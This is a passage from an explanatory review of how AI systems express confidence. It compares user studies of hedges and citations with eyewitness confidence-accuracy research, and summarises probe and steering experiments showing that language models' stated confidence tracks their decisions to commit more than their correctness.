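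The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it reduced their own checking. The estimated chance that someone would click a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the estimated chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. One participant said there was no need to check because the AI had already summarised the key information. The diagram included arguments against the answer, so this is also some evidence that readers may take counterarguments as a sign that someone has already done the checking.

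None of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. One likely reason is that the uncertainty scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which often indicate high confidence in wrong answers. Testing whether people would benefit from good uncertainty information requires an experiment that controls where the hedges appear.

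### Hedges on the right answers and hedges on the wrong ones

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran such an experiment using recordings of a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which piece to place where. The AI picks from 24 similar-looking pieces, and the person can't see which one it picks. An instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" can fit more than one piece, and the AI had picked the right one in about 36% of the moves in the study.

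For the experiment, 210 people read these exchanges and took the place of the person giving instructions. After each of the AI's messages, they rated how confident it sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece. They also said whether they would accept the move or would instead undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The moves were the same for everyone, but each of five groups got different information about them:

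- **Original message:** what the AI had written, which was often vague or simply repeated the instruction.
- **Description:** the original message plus a precise description of the chosen piece.
- **Targeted hedges:** the description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones.
- **Model-driven hedges:** the description, plus the same hedge wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high.
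- **Visible board:** the original message plus a view of the AI's board.

For the model-driven hedges, Poelitz and colleagues asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They added a hedge when these likelihoods were spread widely enough across the pieces, and set the threshold so that the AI would hedge about as often as it was wrong.

The table shows the results. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from each group's average acceptance rates. These values are rough because averages hide differences between people.

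| Group | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Targeted hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Model-driven hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

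When people saw only the original messages, they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed their acceptance of right ones, although the AI sounded just as confident as before. The description contained no marker of honesty, but it gave people something to check against their own instruction, just as a good source gives readers something to check an answer against.

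Targeted hedges helped further. People who saw them accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a hedge, while people who saw only the description accepted 59% of those moves. No right moves carried a hedge, and acceptance of them was 74% with targeted hedges and 79% with only the description, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with targeted hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they already knew which moves were wrong, so the result shows how useful hedges could be at best.

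The model-driven hedges sounded just as doubtful and made people about as cautious, with a criterion of −0.13 compared with −0.14 for the targeted ones. But people's sensitivity was only 0.25, compared with 0.98 with targeted hedges and 0.61 with no hedges at all. The changes from the description group depended on the type of move:

- **Wrong moves with a hedge:** acceptance fell from 57% to 41%.
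- **Right moves with a hedge:** acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.
- **Wrong moves without a hedge:** acceptance rose from 56% to 62%.

If a model hedges some of its answers, people may assume the rest are safe. The rise in acceptance of unhedged errors suggests this, but the evidence is weak. The rise was small, and Poelitz and colleagues do not report it as significant. In the group with targeted hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because those hedges, which were always right, made people more watchful in general.

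How harmful the model-driven hedges were is also uncertain. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People who saw them were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the targeted hedges, but not significantly worse than people who saw descriptions without hedges. The results suggest that badly placed hedges lose the benefit of well-placed ones, and they may also leave people worse off than no hedges would. The participants were also reacting to recordings, so they never saw the AI respond to a question or a correction.

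The model-driven hedges picked out wrong moves hardly better than chance. Of the 42 moves that got one, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The AI's stated belief in its choices had an AUROC of 0.65 across a larger set of moves, but 0.50 on the moves in this experiment, which is no better than chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a better internal uncertainty signal could achieve, and is closer to a test of what happens when a model hedges half of its answers roughly at random.

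### What readers take a hedge to mean

Even a well-placed hedge has no fixed numerical meaning. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected 560 hedged or confident answers written by GPT-5 mini in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. For each language, seven to ten native speakers read each answer and gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI might have in it.

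The average range in English ran from 39% to 61%. In other languages, the average range was between 22 and 29 points wide. Some readers gave ranges for the same phrase that did not overlap. Terranova and colleagues excluded people who gave low figures to very confident phrases or high figures to very doubtful ones. This removed careless answers but may also have removed some real disagreement.

Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence to the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers assigned less to the most confident ones. Each language had its own set of phrases, so these differences may come partly from how GPT-5 mini expresses doubt in each language, not just from how people read it.

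This vagueness limits how well calibrated words can be. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it uses a certain hedge. A reader who takes the hedge to mean 61% confidence will find the model almost perfectly calibrated, while one who takes it to mean 39% will find it underconfident by 21 points. If a researcher assigns "probably" a single percentage to calculate calibration error, the result applies only to readers who interpret the word that way.

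People also do not fully adopt the doubt an AI expresses. In the puzzle experiment, adding model-driven hedges to the descriptions lowered the AI's apparent confidence by 29 points, but people's own estimate that the move was right fell by only 6 points, which was not a significant change.

### Adding a marker to every answer

Uniform steering could make a model hedge on every answer, right or wrong. None of these experiments tested that directly, but the puzzle data allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and that people respond to its answers as they did to the moves that got a model-driven hedge.

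| | No hedges | A hedge on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 522 (87% of 600) | 294 (49% of 600) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 228 (57% of 400) | 164 (41% of 400) |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 70% | 64% |

The hedges would prevent people from accepting 64 wrong answers, but also 228 right ones. If rejecting an answer does neither good nor harm, hedging is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the firm that gains £10 from each right answer and loses £20 on each wrong one, hedging every answer would turn a gain of £660 into a loss of £340. The acceptance rates come from only 13 right moves and 29 wrong ones, so the exact figures mean little. The trade-off would remain with other figures, though, because a hedge on every answer doesn't help people work out which ones to reject.

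Readers might learn to ignore a hedge that they see every time. That would limit the damage, but it would also make the hedge useless on answers that warrant one. Poelitz and colleagues cite Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin (2022), who found that people's willingness to accept a model's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence the model states. To rely on observed accuracy, though, people have to find out how often the model is right.

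Citations would probably have the opposite effect. If a vector made a model name a source in every answer without improving the sources, the results of Ding and colleagues and of Li and Aral suggest that people would trust the answers slightly more, including the wrong ones. A vector that increased both hedges and citations might leave average trust unchanged. A survey of users would then show no problem, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

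## What has eyewitness research found about confidence and accuracy?

Psychologists have studied whether confident eyewitnesses are more accurate since the 1970s, because courts needed to know. Early studies suggested that a witness's confidence had little to do with accuracy, and some American courts now tell juries to be wary of it. Many researchers have since changed their minds and think confidence is a good guide to accuracy if police run a fair test and record the witness's confidence at the right moment.

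In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup, usually of photographs. One person in the lineup is the suspect, and the others, usually five or seven, are fillers, who look similar but are known to be innocent. The suspect is the culprit in a target-present lineup and an innocent lookalike in a target-absent lineup, where the right response is to pick nobody. Each witness picks someone or rejects the lineup, then says how confident they are.

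### A low correlation can hide a steep rise in accuracy

Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) wrote that confidence rarely accounted for more than 5% of the variance in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.22. A meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues (1995) found a higher correlation, 0.41, among witnesses who picked someone. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, point out that later authors often cited this meta-analysis as proof of a weak relationship, although its main finding was that the relationship was stronger than people had thought.

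A correlation is also the wrong statistic for a jury, which needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right. Peter Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996 that the correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it depends on how many witnesses use each level. For example, the invented Model C is right on 85% of its "85%" answers and 35% of its "35%" answers. When it gives half its answers at each level, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.51. If it gave 95% of its answers at the higher level, the correlation would fall to 0.29, even though its answers at each level would be right as often as before.

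Researchers therefore began to plot calibration curves, which show the percentage of correct choices at each level of confidence. In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify. Yet witnesses who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time.

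### Leaving out the errors that police can already see

Juries almost never hear from a witness who picked a filler, because the police know at once that this witness is wrong. A confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC) plot, which Laura Mickes introduced in 2015, leaves those witnesses out. For each level of confidence, it shows:

suspect-identification accuracy = guilty suspects picked ÷ (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

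Many experiments have no designated innocent suspect in the target-absent lineup. Researchers then estimate how often an innocent suspect would be picked by dividing the number of picks from those lineups by the lineup size, which assumes that every member was equally likely to be picked. Wixted and Wells give an example in which highly confident witnesses pick the culprit 80 times and someone from an eight-person target-absent lineup 80 times. A calibration curve counts all 80 errors, so accuracy is 80 ÷ 160, or 50%. A CAC plot counts only 80 ÷ 8 = 10 of them, so accuracy is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

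Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of 15 experiments with fair lineups in this way. When witnesses were 90–100% confident, an average of 97.1% of the suspects they picked were guilty, and no experiment's figure was below 94.2%. When they were 0–20% confident, the average was 63.7%, compared with 50% for random picking. The 97.1% figure is high partly because the calculation leaves out filler picks, but the same experiments also showed almost perfect calibration on average when those errors were included.

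### Why confidence should follow memory

Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Each face in the lineup produces a feeling of familiarity, and the culprit's face usually produces the strongest. A witness picks a face if its familiarity exceeds a criterion, and reports more confidence if it exceeds higher criteria. The first two columns of figures below come from an example by Wixted and Wells. The last column is calculated from those two, assuming that half the lineups contain the culprit.

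| Confidence | Witnesses who pick the culprit | Witnesses who pick an innocent suspect | Picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37% | 2% | 95% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 76% |
| Low | 13% | 9% | 59% |

The explanation works only if the feeling of familiarity comes from the crime. If police show a witness the same suspect several times, the face grows more familiar whether or not the suspect is guilty, but the witness may keep the same criteria. Suppose this made both guilty and innocent suspects more familiar by one standard deviation (measured on the innocent faces). High-confidence accuracy in the example would then fall from 95% to about 81%, even though guilty and innocent faces would be just as distinguishable as before.

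### The pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to witnesses tested under five "pristine" conditions, which they take from a 1998 white paper, *Eyewitness identification procedures* (Wells and colleagues):

1. **Only one suspect is in the lineup.** If everyone is a suspect, a witness who guesses cannot pick someone the police know to be innocent.
2. **The suspect does not stand out.** The fillers should fit the witness's description of the culprit too.
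3. **The witness hears that the culprit may be absent.** Otherwise, people may feel that they have failed if they pick nobody.
4. **The test is double-blind.** The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is, and so cannot give it away.
5. **The witness states their confidence immediately.** Later events can change it.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from lineups that violate the second condition. Stacy Wetmore and colleagues (2015) compared fair lineups with ones in which the suspect stood out. Among witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating, accuracy was 100% with fair lineups and 80% with unfair ones. Melissa Colloff and colleagues (2016) showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were about 86% accurate when everyone or no one in the lineup visibly had the feature, and about 66% accurate when only the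 suspect did. Wixted and Wells could not explain why, even with fair lineups, accuracy was lower in this experiment than in most others.

Breaking the third condition, by not warning witnesses that the culprit might be absent, may do less damage to confidence as a guide to accuracy. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, describe an experiment in which suspect identifications were 93% accurate with or without the warning. They argue that the warning mostly changes how sure witnesses need to be before picking someone, so fewer of them pick anyone.

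Officers who know which person is the suspect can influence a witness's confidence without noticing. In a 2001 experiment by Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe, some lineup administrators wrongly believed that the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of witnesses thought they had received none.

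Witnesses can often adjust their confidence to allow for poor viewing conditions. In an experiment by Matthew Palmer and colleagues (2013), people did worse overall when tested after a week instead of immediately, and when they had seen the culprit for five seconds instead of 90. But high-confidence identifications stayed about equally accurate, apparently because people with weak memories were less often highly confident. This adjustment has limits. Wixted and Wells estimate that high-confidence accuracy fell to roughly 70% at the longest distances in a 2014 study, which used a face-recognition test instead of a lineup.

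### Real witnesses in Houston

Researchers who study real crimes usually don't know which suspects are guilty. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, tried to estimate accuracy anyway from 348 double-blind, six-photo lineups in robbery cases in Houston. Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler only 17 times.

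If an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than any one of the five fillers, 17 filler picks imply about 17 ÷ 5, or roughly three, innocent suspects among the 72 identified with high confidence. About 96% of those identifications would then be correct. Wixted and colleagues also used a formal model in which each witness either recognises the culprit or guesses at random among the six photos. It gave accuracies of 97%, 87% and 64% for high, medium and low confidence.

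Both estimates assume fair lineups. The researchers checked 30 of the lineups by giving people who had not seen the crime a description of the suspect. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance. But if innocent suspects had attracted three times as many picks as a filler, the rough estimate would fall from 96% to about 86%. The formal model also assumes that half the lineups contained the culprit. A second model, based on signal detection theory, estimated that share at 35%. It still estimated high-confidence accuracy at about 97%, but low-confidence accuracy at about 50%.

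Independent evidence of guilt offers a partial check on witnesses' accuracy. Officers reported such evidence more often when the witness had been more confident, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and the officers themselves judged what counted as evidence.

The share of lineups that contain the culprit always affects how likely a witness with a given level of confidence is to be right. The table starts from the averages of the 15 laboratory experiments and assumes that witnesses respond to lineups with and without the culprit as they did in those experiments.

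| Lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at high confidence | Accuracy at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

A police force that puts people in lineups on a hunch will therefore get more false identifications at every level of confidence, even if it runs each lineup perfectly.

### Feedback after the witness has chosen

In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published the first experiments on post-identification feedback, which is information suggesting that a witness chose correctly or incorrectly. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded a series of such experiments, witnesses saw a staged crime and then a lineup that, unknown to them, did not contain the culprit. All of them picked an innocent person. The researchers then randomly told some that they had identified the suspect, told others that they had picked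 someone else, and told the rest nothing.

Researchers later asked the witnesses how confident they had been at the time of the identification, before any feedback. Witnesses who had heard "Good, you identified the suspect" remembered being more confident than those who had not. They also remembered having a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention to the event, though the comment could not have changed either. Most witnesses denied that the comment had influenced their answer about confidence, but it influenced them as much as it influenced those who did not deny it.

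The effect is well replicated. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, combined the early studies and found large effects on remembered certainty, view and attention, and smaller effects on more objective questions, such as how long the culprit was in view. A later meta-analysis, *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014), covered about 7,000 participants and found that confirming feedback raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a normal curve, the average mistaken witness who hears this feedback reports more confidence than about 84% of those who hear none.

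Telling witnesses that their identification was wrong seems to distort their memory of their confidence less than telling them it was right. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, gave 253 mistaken witnesses confirming feedback, disconfirming feedback or none, either immediately or 48 hours later. Only confirming feedback distorted their recollection of how confident they had been.

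Confirming feedback also inflates the confidence of accurate witnesses, but by less. This difference matters because an equal rise for everyone would leave discrimination unchanged. Suppose accurate witnesses start one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones, which gives confidence an AUROC of 0.76. If feedback raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by a full standard deviation and that of accurate ones by half of one, the AUROC would fall to 0.64. The confidence of accurate witnesses may rise less partly because it is often near the top of the scale already, but the loss of information is the same whatever the cause.

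The problem extends to real cases. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* studied 134 witnesses to crimes in the United Kingdom, questioning them before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Even before they learned this, witnesses who had picked the suspect answered several questions about their memory differently from those who had picked a filler. Police lose that information if they ask only afterwards.

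Oregon's Supreme Court said in a 2012 ruling that changes in a witness's confidence after an identification can "increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself", as quoted in slides on the National Academies' website.

### Confidence in the courtroom

Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton shows how much a witness's confidence can change. She studied a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". Police then encouraged her, and at Cotton's trial in 1985 she was certain that he had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked out his photograph.

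Jurors usually see only the witness's later confidence, and it influences them heavily. Smalarz and Wells found that giving witnesses confirming feedback also makes it harder for people to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In a 2004 experiment, mock jurors trusted a confident witness less after learning that the witness had been unsure at the lineup. But in a 2008 experiment, an excuse such as "I was nervous at the time" led mock jurors to discount the early doubt and give more weight to the later confidence. Wixted and Wells suggest that courts could allow only the first statement of confidence as evidence.

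Even a witness's first statement of confidence can be a weaker sign of accuracy in cases that go to trial, because most guilty defendants plead guilty instead. In one example by Wixted and Wells, witnesses confidently identify 10,000 suspects, 98% of whom are guilty. If all 200 innocent suspects but only 3% of the guilty ones go to trial, about 40% of the defendants at trial are innocent. With different assumptions, Wixted and Wells calculate that 96% of the identifications at trial would be correct, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

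### How much should anyone rely on confidence?

*If I'm Certain, Is It True?* (Loftus and Greenspan, 2017) uses a survey of 619 US police agencies from late 2011 to examine how often police meet the pristine conditions. About 84% of agencies warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent, and 69% allowed only one suspect per photo lineup. But only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind, and police recorded witnesses' confidence in their identifications only 76% of the time. Many US states have since adopted better procedures, so these figures are probably out of date.

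A stronger objection is that something may influence a witness's confidence before even a perfect lineup takes place. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical shop assistant who is assaulted, sees a mugshot in a newspaper, decides that it shows the attacker, and later confidently picks the same man from a lineup. The police could meet all five conditions and still record confidence that came from the newspaper. The paper also cites evidence that confidence is a less reliable guide to accuracy for some witnesses, including young children and people aged 40 or over. People who were generally poor at recognising faces were only about 60% accurate when they were 100% confident.

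They also dispute what wrongful convictions show. Wixted and Wells, citing the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, wrote that witnesses in most DNA exoneration cases had initially been unsure. But Garrett, a co-author of the critique, had found trial records for 161 such cases, and witnesses in only 34 (21%) testified that they had been uncertain at first. Adding cases in which witnesses had first picked someone else or nobody, or said they never saw the culprit's face, brings the total to 91 (57%). Only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure. Because feedback distorts memories of confidence, some of the other witnesses may also have been unsure at first, but nobody can now find out.

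Wixted and colleagues argued in 2018 that mistaken identifications made with high confidence on a first test appear to be rare. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that no database records how often they happen. Laboratory studies by James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer supplied some of the evidence for the revised view. But in 2019 the three warned that very long delays or very dim light might combine with a witness's expectation that the culprit is in the lineup, and affect confidence in ways that researchers cannot predict.

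Mickes and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, which is to infer from the strong relationship between confidence and accuracy under pristine conditions that the relationship is weak under all others. They note that in the experiments with unfair lineups, more confident witnesses were still more accurate than less confident ones, although the most confident were wrong more often than with fair lineups. They conclude that jurors who ignored confidence whenever police broke a rule would lose useful evidence. This seems right in general, but it depends on how flawed the lineup is. In one experiment, where the innocent suspect was a slightly altered photo of the culprit, confidence was a weaker guide, and even high-confidence identifications were only about 70% accurate.

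Laboratory evidence strongly supports the claim that confident witnesses are usually more accurate, but it gives much less support to treating 97% as the probability that a particular confident witness is right.

### What carries over to a steered model

The most useful parallel is feedback, which can raise a witness's reported confidence after the witness has made a choice. A steering vector could likewise change how sure a model sounds without changing its accuracy. But researchers usually steer a model while it is writing its answer, so the vector may change the answer too. To reproduce the feedback experiments, they would need to keep the answer fixed and steer only the model's reported confidence. They could then check whether confidence changes by the same amount on right and wrong answers.

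Uniform doubt would affect witnesses much as a stricter criterion affected Model C. If every face in the signal detection example felt one standard deviation less familiar, high-confidence identifications would be about 99% accurate, up from 95%, but only about 16% of witnesses who saw the culprit would make one, down from 37%.

Multiple-choice questions that list no right answer are a simple equivalent of target-absent lineups. Without such questions, a test cannot show whether a model becomes less confident when every option is wrong.

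The 97% figure does not apply to language models because it leaves out filler picks, which police can recognise as errors without knowing who the culprit is. A chatbot's user has no set of known wrong answers that would expose an invented dissertation title. The ordinary calibration curve, which counts every error, is therefore the fairer comparison for a model.

There is also less reason to expect a model's words to reflect its internal state. Wixted and Wells presume that people learn from daily life that a strong memory is usually right. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) add that vague answers, hesitation and "I don't know" can show how much a witness remembers. A steering vector can produce the same vagueness whether or not the model is uncertain.

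Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than a witness. A witness has one memory of an event, and each test can alter it. Most eyewitness experiments therefore compare different people, who may differ in eyesight, caution and how they use a confidence scale. With a model, researchers can add and remove the steering vector and ask the same question thousands of times, so they can directly compare the same model's answers with and without it.

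Researchers need many different questions to find out whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model the same question thousands of times is not equivalent to testing thousands of witnesses, because the model may repeat the same mistake. If it gives the same false dissertation title on every run, a thousand runs would measure precisely how the vector changes its confidence in that title, but they would provide only one example of a wrong answer.

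## What does a model's stated confidence track?

It is unclear whether a language model's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be right, how likely the model is to stand by the answer, or both. The second would help a reader only if the model tends to stand by its right answers.

### Answer first, decide later

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated these possibilities with a design borrowed from animal research. In the original experiments, a rodent picks left or right according to the stronger of two smells, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. The version for language models has three steps, each in a separate request:

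1. The model answers a question.
2. The model sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It uses either ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100.
3. The model sees the question and its answer again, and either commits, which would show the answer to a user, or abstains.

The first two steps do not mention the third. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions.

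Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Their ten-level ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the scaled token probabilities. Kumaran then calculated a second AUROC, the probability that an answer the model commits to had higher confidence than one it abstains on. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

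decision-truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The table shows both AUROCs on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that Kumaran used with four options each.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
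| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence was almost useless for spotting its errors but predicted its later decisions well. Across these questions and a second, mostly scientific set, the median gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness was 0.13 for the ten-level ratings and 0.02 for token probabilities. On SimpleQA, though, the token probabilities of Gemma 3 and GPT-4o also predicted decisions better than they predicted correctness.

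The wording of the third step pushed models towards caution, with a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the gaps across models were about as large as before.

The model's decisions about whether to abstain contained some information about correctness. With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong answers, but also on 65% of its right ones. About 80% of the answers it committed to were therefore right, compared with 64% of all its answers.

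### A threshold could produce the same gap

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence contains only information about correctness. Suppose the invented Model C is perfectly calibrated and decides whether to commit to an answer only by how likely that answer is to be right. It commits to its 85% answers and abstains on its 35% answers. Its confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, so the gap is 0.24.

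Kumaran therefore compares two explanations. In one, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. In the other, stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit that has nothing to do with correctness. To choose between them, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer and removed its influence from stated confidence:

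leftover = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability)

The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to each model's answers. The leftover from the ten-level ratings predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the leftover would be pure noise and predict neither. The reverse analysis removed the influence of stated confidence from token probability, and what remained still predicted correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

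This argument has a weakness. If a model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate that it reports, the noise affects both, so the leftover will predict the decision even under the first explanation. A model that misjudged its own knowledge and acted on that misjudgement would produce the same results as one with a separate readiness to commit.

Kumaran also points out that the leftover sometimes predicted correctness worse than chance, and that extra information about correctness could not explain this. But the method can produce this result by itself. When a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, subtracting the fitted line leaves mostly a reversed copy of the token probabilities. On the second question set, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers 100 out of 100. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness there, so reversing them exactly would give 0.20,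 and the leftover's AUROC was 0.22.

A second analysis avoids this problem by predicting each outcome from all the confidence measures at once. For correctness, token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures could explain together, and the stated ratings typically added about 2%. For the decision, the more informative of the two stated ratings typically added 34%. So for someone who already has these models' token probabilities, stated confidence adds little information about whether an answer is correct, but a lot about what the model will do. The reason for this difference is still unknown.

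### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran found the same gap in four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Across four benchmarks, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16.

In these models, however, stated confidence was not clearly worse than token probability as a guide to correctness. It did better in four of the seven combinations for which token probabilities were available. When Qwen 3 reasoned first, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 on the scientific questions, compared with 0.54 for its token probabilities. One likely reason is that a model's reasoning has often already determined the answer before the model writes the final token, so the probability of that token is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Token probability is also a poor measure of evidence in these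 models, so removing its influence from their stated confidence proves little.

### What Gemma 4's activations predict

Kumaran looked for the decision inside Gemma 4 by training linear probes on its activations at the first token after its answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The same kinds of probe reached 0.68 and 0.53 at the end of the question, before the answer. Much of the information about the decision therefore appears once the model has answered.

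The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, and Miao and Ungar report a similar result for accuracy and stated confidence. This is weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Stronger evidence comes from Gemma 4's behaviour. It abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, so even a perfect predictor of when it abstains would be almost useless for predicting whether its answers are right.

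Kumaran then tested whether steering could change the decision. One vector was the difference of means between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. A second vector used token probability in the same way. Removing the part of the first vector that pointed along the second left a direction specific to stated confidence:

v_specific = v_stated − (v_stated · u)u

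Here u is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. Steering towards low confidence along this direction made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less often, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the corresponding direction for token probability also changed how often it abstained.

Kumaran compared the steered runs with unsteered ones but did not include a random-direction control. Random disturbance might raise abstention, but it would be less likely to produce opposite effects when the vector's sign changed. The answers were already fixed, so steering could not change accuracy. The experiment shows that a direction derived from stated confidence can alter a decision even after its overlap with token probability is removed.

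### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so automatically after answering and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 answering trivia questions, focusing on the line break just after the answer. A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating.

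Several interventions at the line break nonetheless changed the rating:

- **Steering:** adding a confidence vector there raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering the token where the rating begins worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break did nothing.
- **Restoring:** replacing the answer's tokens with averages made the rating collapse to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
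- **Swapping:** activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and the answer's words stayed the same.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between tokens. Stopping the rating token from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, stopping the rating token from reading the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% in the control. The model therefore seems to assess its answer straight away, store the assessment after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The effects were only partial, so the information probably reaches the rating by other routes too.

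These experiments resemble the feedback given to eyewitnesses, because they change reported confidence after the answer is fixed. But Kumaran and colleagues wanted to locate the signal, so they measured how far the ratings moved. They did not measure whether the ratings moved by different amounts for right and wrong answers.

Their results also show that stated confidence is more than a report of token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

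### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models abstain by adding a fifth option, "5", to four-option questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. With the new option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 30.0% right. It behaved as if it had a soft threshold, abstaining about half the time when its scaled token probability was 77%.

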